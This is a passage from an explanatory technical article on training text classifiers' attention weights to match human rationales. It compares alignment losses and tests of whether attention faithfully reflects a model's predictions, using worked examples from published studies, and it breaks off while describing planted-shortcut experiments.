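# Does attention trained on human labels stay faithful when the labels are noisy or few?

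## Attention, human rationales and faithfulness

Attention supervision trains a model to shift its attention weights towards the parts of an input that people have marked as justifying the input's label. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the review sentence "I hate this movie", which is labelled negative. A person asked to explain the label would probably highlight "hate", and that highlighted word is the rationale. In images, the rationale is a region.

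The method is meant to train the model to attend to "hate" because it uses that word to reach its answer. Researchers disagree about whether this works even when the human marks are good. In practice, the marks contain mistakes and are usually few.

### What an attention weight is

A neural text classifier turns each word i into a list of numbers, a vector h_i. An attention layer gives every word a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights a_i that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The layer then mixes the vectors in those proportions:

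z = Σ a_i h_i

The model predicts the label from z. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) uses a classifier of this form. If the four words of "I hate this movie" receive the weights 0.05, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.20, then "hate" supplies 70 per cent of the mixture.

Attention weights are easy to read as an explanation because each one is attached to a word, they add up like shares of credit, and they require no computation beyond the prediction itself. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, describe the weights as showing how much each word influenced the prediction, but add that nothing guarantees this.

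A word's attention weight can differ from its influence on the prediction. Suppose the last step of the classifier multiplies z by a parameter vector θ and predicts "negative" when the result is below zero. Then θ·z = Σ a_i (θ·h_i), so each word contributes its weight times the evidence in its vector. If the evidence in the four vectors is 0, −4, 0 and −1, the total is −3.0, of which "hate" supplies −2.8, and the weights give roughly the right picture. Now suppose the earlier layers of the network copy the sentiment of "hate" into all four vectors, so that each carries −3. Because the weights sum to 1, the total is −3 whatever their individual values, and they don't show which word the prediction came from.

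*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, points out that attention weights usually fall on contextualised representations, so the vector for one word already holds information about its neighbours. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed the consequence in *Attention is not Explanation* with a negative film review, where moving the weight from "waste" to "was" left the prediction practically unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention offers an explanation, which need not be the only one, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants.

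Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most later language models, compute attention in many parallel "heads" across stacked layers, so researchers have to decide which weights to call the model's attention. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights from a special classification token to each word, in one head of one layer. Other groups use the whole final layer or every head in the network. A heat map from a transformer therefore shows only part of the model's computation.

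### Why train attention on rationales

Rationales predate the attention layer. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the phrases in a film review that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it. A label marks a review as negative but doesn't identify which of its several hundred words made it so, and a classifier needs many examples to work that out. They used the highlights to narrow the search and so reduce the number of labelled examples needed. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which has no attention weights, so they deleted the highlighted phrases and required the classifier to be less sure of what remained.

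Later researchers applied human rationales more directly, through the attention weights. They add a penalty, called an alignment loss, to the ordinary training objective. The penalty grows as the weights move away from the rationale. Some papers call this method attention regularisation.

Attention supervision belongs to a wider family, explanation supervision, and much of the image work in that family does not supervise attention weights. For instance, *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains vision models against segmentation masks, which outline the object in each picture. The paper uses the word "attention" for a saliency map computed with Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients, the sensitivity of the output to small changes inside the network. Such a map does not give the proportions in which the model mixes its inputs, as attention weights do, so results from this work need care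 when applied to attention weights.

One reason to train models on human explanations is still to learn from little data. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, find that researchers also want better accuracy on out-of-domain data, less bias, and better explanations from the model. Improving out-of-domain accuracy and reducing bias largely depend on keeping the model from using shortcuts. For example, if the negative reviews in a training set happen to be full of question marks, a model can do well by relying on question marks, but it will fail on reviews from another website. No sensible annotator would highlight a question mark as the reason a review is negative, so penalizing the model for departing from the human rationale should steer it back to the words.

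Attention is also trained on human rationales to produce explanations that people will accept. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges preferred the explanations of a model whose attention was trained on rationales to those of a model without such training. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that, in content moderation, explanations learned from expert rationales can build trust among users.

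These aims require different things of the attention weights. If the aim is only a more accurate classifier, the weights need not explain anything. Removing a shortcut requires changing what the model uses. Winning acceptance strictly requires changing only what the reader sees, and a training method could do that without changing the basis of the prediction.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies the model and so will be inaccurate somewhere. Researchers usually measure plausibility by the overlap between the explanation and a human rationale, or by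 asking people to judge the explanation. The "attention alignment" of Hundal and colleagues, which is the overlap between a saliency map and the outline of the object, is also a measure of plausibility.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish between the words people rely on, the words the model relies on, and the attention weights, which may or may not coincide. Plausibility is how well the weights match the words people rely on, and faithfulness is how well they match those the model relies on. Only the weights can be observed directly. A human rationale approximates what people rely on, and what the model relies on has to be inferred, for example by deleting words and seeing how the prediction changes.

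Either property can hold without the other. For an illustration, suppose that in some training set the unhappy reviewers mostly wrote "movie" and the happy ones "film", so that "movie" became a shortcut for the negative label. A model that correctly calls "I hate this movie" negative might then be in any of these states:

| Word with the largest attention weight | Word that drives the prediction | Plausible? | Faithful? |
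|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | "hate" | yes | yes |
| "hate" | "movie" | yes | no |
| "movie" | "movie" | no | yes |
| "this" | "hate" | no | no |

Three of the four combinations of plausibility and faithfulness appear in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues. Their GFBF dataset contains sentences in which one thing helps or harms another, such as "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". Without training on rationales, attention tended to fall on words like "Medicare", which were not decisive for either people or the model. After training on rationales, it moved to "hurt" and was both plausible and faithful. On their other dataset, MPQA, where the task is to identify who feels what about whom, the same training produced weights that crowd workers usually found sensible but that were worse than chance at identifying the word the model depended on most. The researchers suspect that the cause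 is MPQA's rationales, which are longer and include words the model doesn't need.

Herrewijnen and colleagues built a dataset in which attention can be faithful but implausible. They changed the punctuation in some film reviews, using only exclamation marks in positive reviews and only question marks in negative ones. A model trained on this dataset can classify reviews by punctuation. If it does, and its attention is also on the "!", the weights correctly show what drove the prediction, even though no reader would accept "!" as a reason for liking a film.

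That explanation is useful to a developer because it exposes the shortcut. An alignment loss, however, penalises the weight on "!" because no person marked it. The model can lower the penalty by no longer using the punctuation, which is the intended result, or by moving the weight to "enchanting" while the punctuation still determines the label by another route. If it moves the weight, the explanation looks more plausible but is less faithful than before. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who consults a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

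### Faithfulness concerns the model, not the label

Human annotators give each training text a label and a rationale for that label. The definition of faithfulness includes neither, because it concerns only how the attention relates to the model. Whether a label is correct therefore does not by itself determine whether the attention is faithful.

Suppose annotators sometimes highlight "movie" by mistake instead of "hate". A model trained on enough of these errors might come to depend on "movie" and give it the largest weight. Its attention would be faithful, even though the model would be poor. The labels can also be wrong. If several reviews containing "hate" are labelled positive in the training set, the model may learn to predict "positive" from "hate", with its attention on "hate". The attention would then be a good explanation of a wrong prediction, because it correctly identifies the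 word that produced the prediction and so helps us find the mistake.

Even when the human rationale is flawless, attention trained to match it may not be faithful. The alignment loss depends only on the attention weights, not on how the rest of the network uses them, so it can be low whether or not the model relies on the word "hate". *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) found that training top-layer attention on rationales made the attention look far more human, but other attribution methods showed little sign that the model had come to rely more on the marked words.

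Label errors may still affect faithfulness. Labels shape both the model and its attention during training, so bad ones may well make the attention less faithful to the model, though the definition also allows for them to make it more faithful. We therefore can't infer faithfulness from label quality alone. *REFER* (2023) found no clear relationship between faithfulness and the number of human rationales available, though it trains a separate rationale extractor rather than attention weights.

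Agreement with people therefore cannot serve as the test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg say that an evaluation of faithfulness should involve neither human-provided gold labels nor human opinions of the explanation's quality. They reason that people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A score for matching human rationales measures plausibility, however carefully a team collects them.

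### Noise and budget

The human rationales available for training attention are imperfect and few. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report agreement between annotators of 0.49 for the rationales in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 English social-media posts, and 0.62 for those in HateBRXplain, a Portuguese collection marked by two experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some rationales are also incomplete by design, since the guidelines of Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they need not mark everything. For three of the four annotators in that study, giving rationales along with the label took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as giving the label alone, and for the fourth it took about four and a half times as long. Nguyen and colleagues call training on human annotation an ideal scenario because,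 for most tasks, the annotations do not exist and are costly to obtain. A fixed annotation budget can pay several people to mark the same few hundred texts, which reveals their disagreements, or one person to mark each of many more texts, which leaves any disagreements hidden.

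## How a human rationale becomes a training loss

Training uses each human rationale in the same way, however many a team collects. The annotator's marks become target attention weights, a loss term measures how far the model's weights are from those targets, and training adjusts the network to reduce both that distance and its classification errors.

### From marks to target weights

A human rationale gives each word a mark m_i, which is 1 if the word is highlighted and 0 otherwise. For "I hate this movie" with "hate" highlighted, the marks are (0, 1, 0, 0). Attention weights must sum to 1, but the marks sum to the number of highlighted words, so most researchers first convert the marks into target weights t_i.

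The simplest conversion divides each mark by the number of marked words, k:

t_i = m_i / k

"Hate" then has a target of 1 and the other words have 0. If the annotator had also highlighted "movie", each word would have 0.5. Zhong and colleagues use this conversion. So does *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021), which trains models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its marks come from written explanations. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", an annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The paper marks each word of the pair that also occurs in the explanation, except function words such as "a", so "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog" have a target of 0.25 each.

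The other common conversion is a softmax:

t_i = exp(m_i) / Σ_j exp(m_j)

Since exp(1) is 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, "hate" has a target of 2.718 / 5.718 = 0.475. Each of the three unmarked words has a target of 0.175, so together they have more than half of the target attention.

Longer texts make this worse. Herrewijnen and colleagues use film reviews that average 489 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 33 are marked. Dividing by the number of marked tokens gives each of them 0.030 and the rest zero. Softmax gives each marked token 0.0050 and each unmarked one 0.0018, which leaves 84 per cent of the target on unmarked text. A model that matched this target exactly would spread its attention almost evenly.

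Dividing the marks by a small number, called a temperature, before applying the softmax makes the target sharper again. A temperature of 0.2 raises "hate" to 0.98. According to Eilertsen and colleagues, HateXplain averaged the marks of several annotators and then used a softmax with a temperature. It isn't always clear which conversion a study used. Ferreira and colleagues say that they divide by the number of marked tokens, but Herrewijnen and colleagues list the same study among those that use softmax.

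Eilertsen and colleagues skip the conversion and compare the attention weights directly with the 0/1 marks. If two words are marked, each has a target of 1, but all the weights sum to 1, so the two weights can't both reach it. Squared error is lowest when each marked word gets 0.5. The best attention is therefore the same as under division, but the loss never falls to zero.

Some texts, such as harmless posts, have nothing to highlight and so have no rationale. Eilertsen and colleagues switch the penalty off for such posts. Zhong and colleagues spread the target evenly over a sentence that expresses no relation between the two things in question. Marks can also be graded. If three annotators highlight "hate" and one of them also highlights "movie", the average marks are 1 and 1/3, and dividing each by their sum gives targets of 0.75 and 0.25. Muscato and colleagues train on graded marks like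 these to preserve the differences between annotators.

### Adding the penalty to the objective

Training then minimises a sum of two losses:

L = L_class + λ L_align

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. L_align is the alignment loss, and λ sets its weight, so λ = 0 gives ordinary training. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in several languages, weights the two losses by 1 − α and α. This is equivalent, with α = 0.6 corresponding to λ = 1.5.

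At each step, the model processes a batch of texts and produces predictions and attention weights. The training procedure computes both losses and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower their sum. A text with a label but no rationale contributes only to L_class. After training, the model makes predictions from the text alone, without rationales.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose that the model currently gives "I hate this movie" the weights a = (0.10, 0.40, 0.20, 0.30), and that the target is (0, 1, 0, 0). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

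Σ t_i log(t_i / a_i) = 1 × log(1 / 0.40) = 0.92

The three unmarked words drop out because their targets are zero. The mean squared error counts all four:

(1/n) Σ (a_i − t_i)² = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.125

The table gives these and three other common losses for the same attention weights, under both conversions. In the order loss, u is the largest weight on any unmarked word.

| Loss | Formula | Target by division | Target by softmax |
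|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Σ t_i log(t_i / a_i) | 0.92 | 0.062 |
| Mean squared error | (1/n) Σ (a_i − t_i)² | 0.125 | 0.0069 |
| Mean absolute error | (1/n) Σ abs(a_i − t_i) | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Order loss | Σ over marked words of [min(a_i / u − 1, 0)]² | 0 | 0 |
| Attention mass | (1/n) Σ over unmarked words of a_i | 0.15 | 0.15 |

KL divergence grows without limit as the weight on a marked word approaches zero, while squared error stays bounded. If "hate" had a weight of 0.01 and the other words 0.33 each, the gradient on the score behind "hate" would be 0.99 for KL divergence and about 0.007 for mean squared error. KL divergence therefore corrects badly misplaced attention much faster, but it moves attention just as strongly towards a word that an annotator marked by mistake.

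The order loss is more lenient. It is zero when every marked word outweighs every unmarked one, as "hate" does here with 0.40 against 0.30. If "movie" had 0.50 instead, the loss would be (0.40 / 0.50 − 1)² = 0.04. Attention mass depends only on the total weight outside the rationale, so a model could put all its attention on one of five marked words without penalty. Researchers have since designed other losses for noisy marks.

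Some studies use cross-entropy. In *X-MuTeST* the loss is −Σ m_i log a_i, which equals the KL divergence when only one word is marked. Each additional marked word adds a term, so a long rationale contributes more to the loss than a short one.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of losses in *ER-Test*. They trained a transformer on short film reviews, with a rationale for every review, and tested it on product, restaurant and long film reviews. In some runs they supervised the attention weights of the final layer, and in others a gradient-based attribution or a separately learned one. They measured accuracy but not plausibility or faithfulness.

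Supervising attention raised the model's average accuracy on the three out-of-domain sets from 90.7 per cent without rationales to between 91.4 and 92.2, depending on the loss, from 92.1 to between 93.9 and 94.8, and from 89.8 to between 94.8 and 96.7. Using an attention loss therefore mattered more than which one was used. The choice of loss mattered more for the gradient-based attribution, where accuracy on long film reviews was 84.5 per cent with the order loss and 95.5 with absolute error.

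Joshi and colleagues concluded that absolute error was the best loss overall for sentiment, and that no loss was consistently best for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that absolute error is strict enough to teach the model something but doesn't force every marked word to be equally important. The sizes of the losses may explain the result instead. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, these sizes differ greatly and the comparison used λ = 1 throughout, so it tested the losses' sizes as well as their shapes. When Herrewijnen and colleagues tuned λ separately for each loss, none outperformed all the others.

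### Choosing the weights to supervise

The formulas require a single list of attention weights, one per word. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, and in each head every token has its own weights over all the tokens. The resulting 144 tables must be reduced to one list before the formulas can be used.

Most researchers start with the attention weights of the classification token, which BERT places before the text and whose final vector feeds the classifier. These weights show which words the token's vector draws on in a given layer. Muscato and colleagues also try averaging the weights from every token, which measures how much attention a word receives from the whole text. In left-to-right models such as GPT-Neo, a token can attend only to what comes before it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) suggests that this may make attention supervision less effective than in BERT.

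The heads can be supervised one by one or through their average. If one head gives "hate" a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0, the average is 0.4, the same as if both had given it 0.4. Only a loss on each head can distinguish these cases. Herrewijnen et al. and Ferreira et al. average over all the heads in the final layer.

Stacey and colleagues tested how many of BERT's attention heads to supervise, using about 550,000 sentence pairs. They supervised each final-layer head alone, ranked the heads by the gain each gave, and then supervised the top 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together. Supervising all twelve improved accuracy, but by less than supervising only the top three. They reason that heads have different functions, so training them all to attend to the same words can interfere with some of those functions.

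With three heads, accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 89.77 to 90.17 per cent, averaged over 25 runs. It rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on sentence pairs from other sources and by 1.6 on a set designed to defeat common shortcuts, but did not improve on another especially hard set. A variant that applied KL divergence to the average of all the heads gained about half as much on the ordinary test set. Shuffling the targets among the words lowered accuracy to 89.50, below the unsupervised model, so on this task the gain did depend on which words people had marked. Like the earlier results, these measure accuracy rather than faithfulness.

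Studies agree less about which layer to supervise. Stacey and colleagues found that the final layer worked better than earlier ones. Eilertsen and colleagues found little difference in accuracy or overlap with human rationales among layers 6 to 11, or among heads, and chose head 7 of layer 8. If almost any head can learn to reproduce the rationale without reducing accuracy, a good match in one head is weak evidence that the head was important to the prediction.

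### Setting λ

A value of λ that works for one loss may not work for another, largely because of text length. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly, while the targets divide attention equally among the marked words. For four words with one marked, the mean squared error is 0.19 and the KL divergence is 1.39. For 489 tokens with 33 marked, the mean squared error is 0.00006, about 3,000 times smaller, while the KL divergence rises to 2.70. The mean squared error shrinks because each weight in a long text is tiny and the formula averages the squared differences over all the tokens. Stacey and colleagues add up the squared differences instead of averaging them, and found that λ = 1 worked best for BERT on their short sentence pairs.

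Softmax targets make the problem worse because they are nearly uniform. In an untrained BERT reading the film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.0000008 and a KL divergence of 0.084. The classification loss for two labels starts at about 0.69, so with λ = 1 the squared error would have practically no effect on training. They therefore multiply the alignment loss by a balancing factor, the ratio of the two losses before training, and also tune λ. For BERT on these reviews, the factor was 0.42 for attention mass and about 54 million for squared error.

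The best λ also changed with the amount of data, even after this correction. For squared error on the film reviews, it fell from 61 with 100 training examples to 8.6 with 200, 0.34 with 500 and 0.10 with all 1,472, as expected if rationales add more when there are few labels. For KL divergence, it fell from 7.6 to 1.0 and then 0.28, but rose to 11.2 with the full set. Each search had only 20 trials, so some of the variation is probably chance.

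When rationales cover only part of the training set, the alignment loss shrinks in proportion. Zhong and colleagues compensate by dividing the loss on each remaining rationale by the fraction they kept. With a tenth of the rationales, each one, including any mistake in it, counts ten times as much.

These searches usually pick the λ that gives the best classification, which is not necessarily the one that gives the most faithful attention. Classification scores may also barely differ between values of λ. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 100 on HateXplain, a score for overlap with human rationales rose from 0.02 at λ = 0 to 0.40 at λ = 0.05 and 0.57 at λ = 100, while the classification score stayed between 0.67 and 0.69.

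Ferreira and colleagues also try replacing the fixed λ with a ceiling on the alignment loss, set close to the lowest value that training on that loss alone can reach. They then minimise the classification loss subject to this ceiling. If the optimisation succeeds, this guarantees a close match to the rationale, but it may reduce accuracy.

### Saliency maps in place of attention

In the joint objective of Ferreira and colleagues, L_align can compare the rationale with scores from any attribution method, not only attention weights. The method has to be differentiable, so that training can follow its gradient, and fast enough to run at every step.

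In image work that method is often Grad-CAM, as in the experiments of Hundal and colleagues. An image network produces a stack of feature maps F_j, grids that show where in the picture each learned feature is active. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a label would change with each map, averages that sensitivity over the grid to get a coefficient w_j, and combines the maps:

M = max(0, Σ w_j F_j)

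Suppose one feature map is active over a boat and another is equally active over the water around it. If their coefficients for the label "boat" are 0.2 and 0.8, the saliency map is four times as bright over the water as over the boat. The human rationale is an outline of the boat, with each pixel marked 1 inside and 0 outside. The training procedure can rescale the saliency map to the size of the picture and compare it with the rationale pixel by pixel, using squared or absolute error. The brightness over the water raises the loss because the rationale is 0 there.

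The map includes the coefficient w_j, so the network can reduce this loss by making its output less sensitive to the water feature. Attention weights contain no such coefficient, so a saliency loss acts on part of the path to the output that an attention loss doesn't, though Grad-CAM still summarises the network at only one layer.

Text models can use gradients too. Joshi et al. and Ferreira et al. supervise scores computed by multiplying each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. These scores need not sum to 1, so Ferreira et al. compare them with the original 0/1 marks.

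### What the loss constrains

In BERT, "I hate this movie" has six tokens, including the classification token and a marker at the end. Each of the 144 heads has 36 attention weights for this sentence, for a total of 5,184. A loss on the classification token's attention in one head applies directly to six of them. If the loss uses the average of the 12 final-layer heads, it applies to six averages, and the individual heads can differ as long as the averages match the target.

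The gradient of the alignment loss also changes the layers below the supervised attention, because those layers supply the vectors from which the network computes attention scores. When Stacey and colleagues supervised three heads in the final layer, the share of attention that the layer below placed on the first sentence of each pair rose from 31 to 55 per cent.

The gradient from the attention loss doesn't reach the other heads in the same layer, the parameters that produce the vectors the supervised head mixes, or the classifier. Only the classification loss trains these directly, and it favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person marked it. The lower layers can also pass information between words before the supervised head mixes their vectors. Each transformer layer also adds the classification token's previous vector to the new mixture, so information already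 in that vector reaches the classifier without passing through the final attention weights.

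## Tests of whether attention reflects the prediction

Researchers infer which words a model used by changing the input, the attention weights or the training data, and checking whether the effect on the prediction matches what they would expect from the attention weights.

Suppose a classifier gives "I hate this awful movie" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The table lists invented attention weights for the five words and the effect of deleting each word in turn.

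| Word | Attention weight | Probability of "negative" without the word | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| this | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| awful | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| movie | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The model depends most on "hate" but gives its largest weight to "movie", so a good test should find fault with this attention.

### Overlap with human rationales

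Two common measures of overlap are AUC and intersection over union. Suppose an annotator marked "hate" and "awful". The AUC, which Herrewijnen and colleagues and Ferreira and colleagues both use, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has more attention than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The marked word has more attention in four of the six possible pairs, all except the two with "movie", so the AUC is 0.67. Intersection over union takes the words with the most attention, here "movie" and "hate", and divides the number that are also marked by the number of words in either set, which gives 1/3.

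Both scores measure only plausibility, because neither formula contains the prediction. Replacing the classifier's last layer with one that outputs "negative" for every text would not change either score.

These scores are also circular for attention trained on rationales, because the alignment loss optimizes the same agreement that the scores measure. A high AUC on new texts shows only that the model has learned to find the words people would mark.

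Attention that perfectly matches the human rationales could still do poorly on the tests below. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, a 2020 study of six datasets, applied automatic faithfulness metrics to human rationales and found that some scored poorly. It also found cases where the metrics were misleading.

### Deleting one word at a time

The leave-one-out test compares two rankings of the words, one by attention weight and one by the drop in the last column of the table. Jain and Wallace measure the agreement with Kendall's τ:

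τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Our five words form ten pairs. Two of them are in opposite orders, because "movie" ranks above "hate" and "awful" by attention but below them by drop, so τ = 0.6.

A high τ shows that attention broadly follows the effect of single deletions. But because τ counts every pair equally, it can be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong, as it is here. Very peaked attention can also produce a low τ despite ranking the most important word first. If the weights were 0.04, 0.90, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, "hate" would correctly get nearly all the attention, but τ would be −0.2 because the four small weights are in the wrong order.

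Zhong and colleagues avoid this by considering only the most influential word, i*, which they find by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown word" token. They then count how far down the attention ranking a reader must go to reach it:

probes-needed = 1 + the number of words j with a_j > a_i*

mass-needed = Σ a_j over the words j with a_j > a_i*

The published formula for mass-needed also adds 1, but the reported values are below 1. In the example, "hate" has the second-highest attention weight, so probes-needed is 2 and mass-needed is 0.40. With the peaked weights, probes-needed would be 1 and mass-needed would be 0, the best possible scores. The same formulas measure plausibility if i* is a word that a person marked.

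Low values mean that the word with the largest single effect ranks near the top by attention. High values are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues treat a mass-needed of 0.5 as chance, but chance is 0.5 only for long texts with nearly flat attention. If i* were equally likely to be any of our five words, the average mass-needed would be 0.58 for the weights in the table and 0.76 for the peaked ones. A score above 0.5, such as the 0.69 they report for MPQA, therefore doesn't by itself show that attention was worse than chance.

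All single-word tests can underrate words whose meanings overlap. Deleting "hate" lowers the probability by only 0.20 because "awful" is still there. Suppose deleting both lowers it by 0.50, more than the two separate drops combined. With two stronger synonyms, each separate drop could be close to zero, and the test would rate both words as unimportant.

### Deleting or keeping several words

*ERASER* uses two scores that can handle several words at once. Let r be the k words with the most attention, and p the probability of the label that the model originally predicted:

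comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without r)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(r alone)

A good result combines high comprehensiveness, which means the model needed the selected words, with low sufficiency, which means those words were enough for its prediction.

For k = 1, attention selects "movie". Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. If the model gives "movie" alone a probability of 0.50, sufficiency is 0.45, so the selection fails both tests. For k = 2, attention selects "movie" and "hate". If the model gives "hate movie" a probability of 0.94, sufficiency is 0.01, which is almost perfect, even though the selection omits "awful" and includes "movie", which hardly matters. Comprehensiveness does reflect the omission. If the probability without "movie" and "hate" is 0.65, comprehensiveness is 0.30, compared with 0.50 for deleting "hate" and "awful". Because the scores depend so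 much on k, *ERASER* averages them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

*ERASER* applied these scores to ordinary attention, trained without rationales, and to LIME, an attribution method that repeatedly deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On film reviews, attention agreed better with human rationales than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28 on a measure of ranking), but its comprehensiveness was lower (0.13 against 0.19, with random scores at 0.06). On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, attention again agreed better with human rationales, but its comprehensiveness was 0.036, barely above the 0.029 for random scores, while LIME reached 0.213. Part of LIME's lead may come from the test itself, since LIME and comprehensiveness both rely on how predictions change when words are deleted.

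The scores also depend on how far a model's output can fall. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) adjusts for this by dividing them by the drop that a blank text causes. If our model gives a blank text 0.50, the largest expected drop is 0.45, and the comprehensiveness of "movie" becomes 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11. The paper also reverses sufficiency so that high values are good, which makes its numbers easy to misread beside those of *ERASER*.

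Sufficiency may reveal little about what a model can learn from a rationale. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (December 2025) found that the sufficiency of rationales appeared unrelated to how well models identify which tokens belong to a rationale. It recommends further work on metrics that capture this information.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting "hate" and "movie" from "I hate this awful movie" leaves "I this awful", which no reviewer would write. The model's probability may fall because the deleted words were evidence for its prediction, or because it wasn't trained on text like this.

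Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection more precisely. For a given trained model, removing the words did cause the drop, but people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. If a BERT model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in that training. The model's output then depends largely on its starting parameters and the random seed. An importance score calculated from that output depends on them too.

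One study compared five ways of removing words: cutting them out, replacing them with a mask token, setting their vectors to zero, blocking attention to them, and averaging over replacements proposed by a language model. Models handled mask tokens and blocked attention best. For BERT on short film reviews, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, even with the same words removed. Two studies that report "comprehensiveness" may therefore get different numbers only because they remove words differently.

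Their remedy is to include texts with most of the words removed in the training data. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary texts by 0.7 points. It also changed the faithfulness scores, and sometimes which method scored better. On sentence pairs from SNLI, the Anchors method had better sufficiency than LIME for normally trained models (11.9 against 20.0 percentage points, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency for the retrained ones (31.0 against 27.1). The remedy has to be applied during training, so it can't fix a test of a model that is already trained.

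Training a model's attention on rationales may change how the model reacts to sentences with words removed. Its comprehensiveness score could then be higher or lower than that of a model trained without rationales, even if both models' attention is equally faithful on normal text.

### Removing words and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses the problem differently. Researchers delete the highest-scoring words from every training and test text, train a new model on what is left, and measure

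accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

They repeat this for several fractions of the words. Because the new model is trained on incomplete sentences, a large fall in accuracy means that the deleted words carried information about the label that the remaining words could not replace. In our example, deleting words by attention would remove "movie" first, and a new model could learn to classify the review from "hate" and "awful" with no loss of accuracy.

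But the retrained model may rely on different words from the model whose attention is being tested. If the original relied on "hate" and attention correctly identified it, the retrained model might do just as well using "awful", and faithful attention would get a poor score. Hase and colleagues also note that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it can't assess the explanation of a single prediction.

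ROAR is especially unsuitable for attention trained on human rationales. People mark words that reveal the label, so deleting those words should lower the accuracy of almost any retrained model, even if the original model ignored them and relied on a shortcut. Plausible attention can therefore score well on ROAR whether or not it is faithful.

### Comparison with other attribution methods

Researchers can also compare attention with the scores of an attribution method instead of deleting words. Some methods use a single gradient for each word, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. SHAP estimates each word's average contribution when different sets of other words are present. If such a method scored our five words 0.02, 0.55, 0.03, 0.30 and 0.10, it would rank them in the same order as the deletions did, and its τ with attention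 would again be 0.6.

Supervised attention must be compared with an attribution method that the alignment loss did not train. Ferreira and colleagues propose comparing that method's scores before and after attention supervision. If the model relies more on "hate" and "awful" after supervision, those words' attribution scores should rise along with their attention weights. Herrewijnen and colleagues use SHAP in this way. Li and colleagues, by contrast, trained attention to match Integrated Gradients, so agreement between the two in their models is not independent evidence.

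However, attribution methods disagree with each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the size of the gradient ranks "eastwood" as the most important token, while LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input both rank it as the least important. Integrated Gradients ranks it in the middle. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) shows a negative review for which one method's top word is "bless" and LIME's is "then". So if attention disagrees with a single method, either could be wrong. A result that holds across several methods is stronger evidence, but methods that all delete words can share the same errors.

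### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the data so that they know which tokens determine a label. Bastings and colleagues inserted special tokens into real texts and set each text's label according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token always meant "negative" and another "positive". They added these texts to the original data, making it 20 per cent larger, and trained a model on the mixture.

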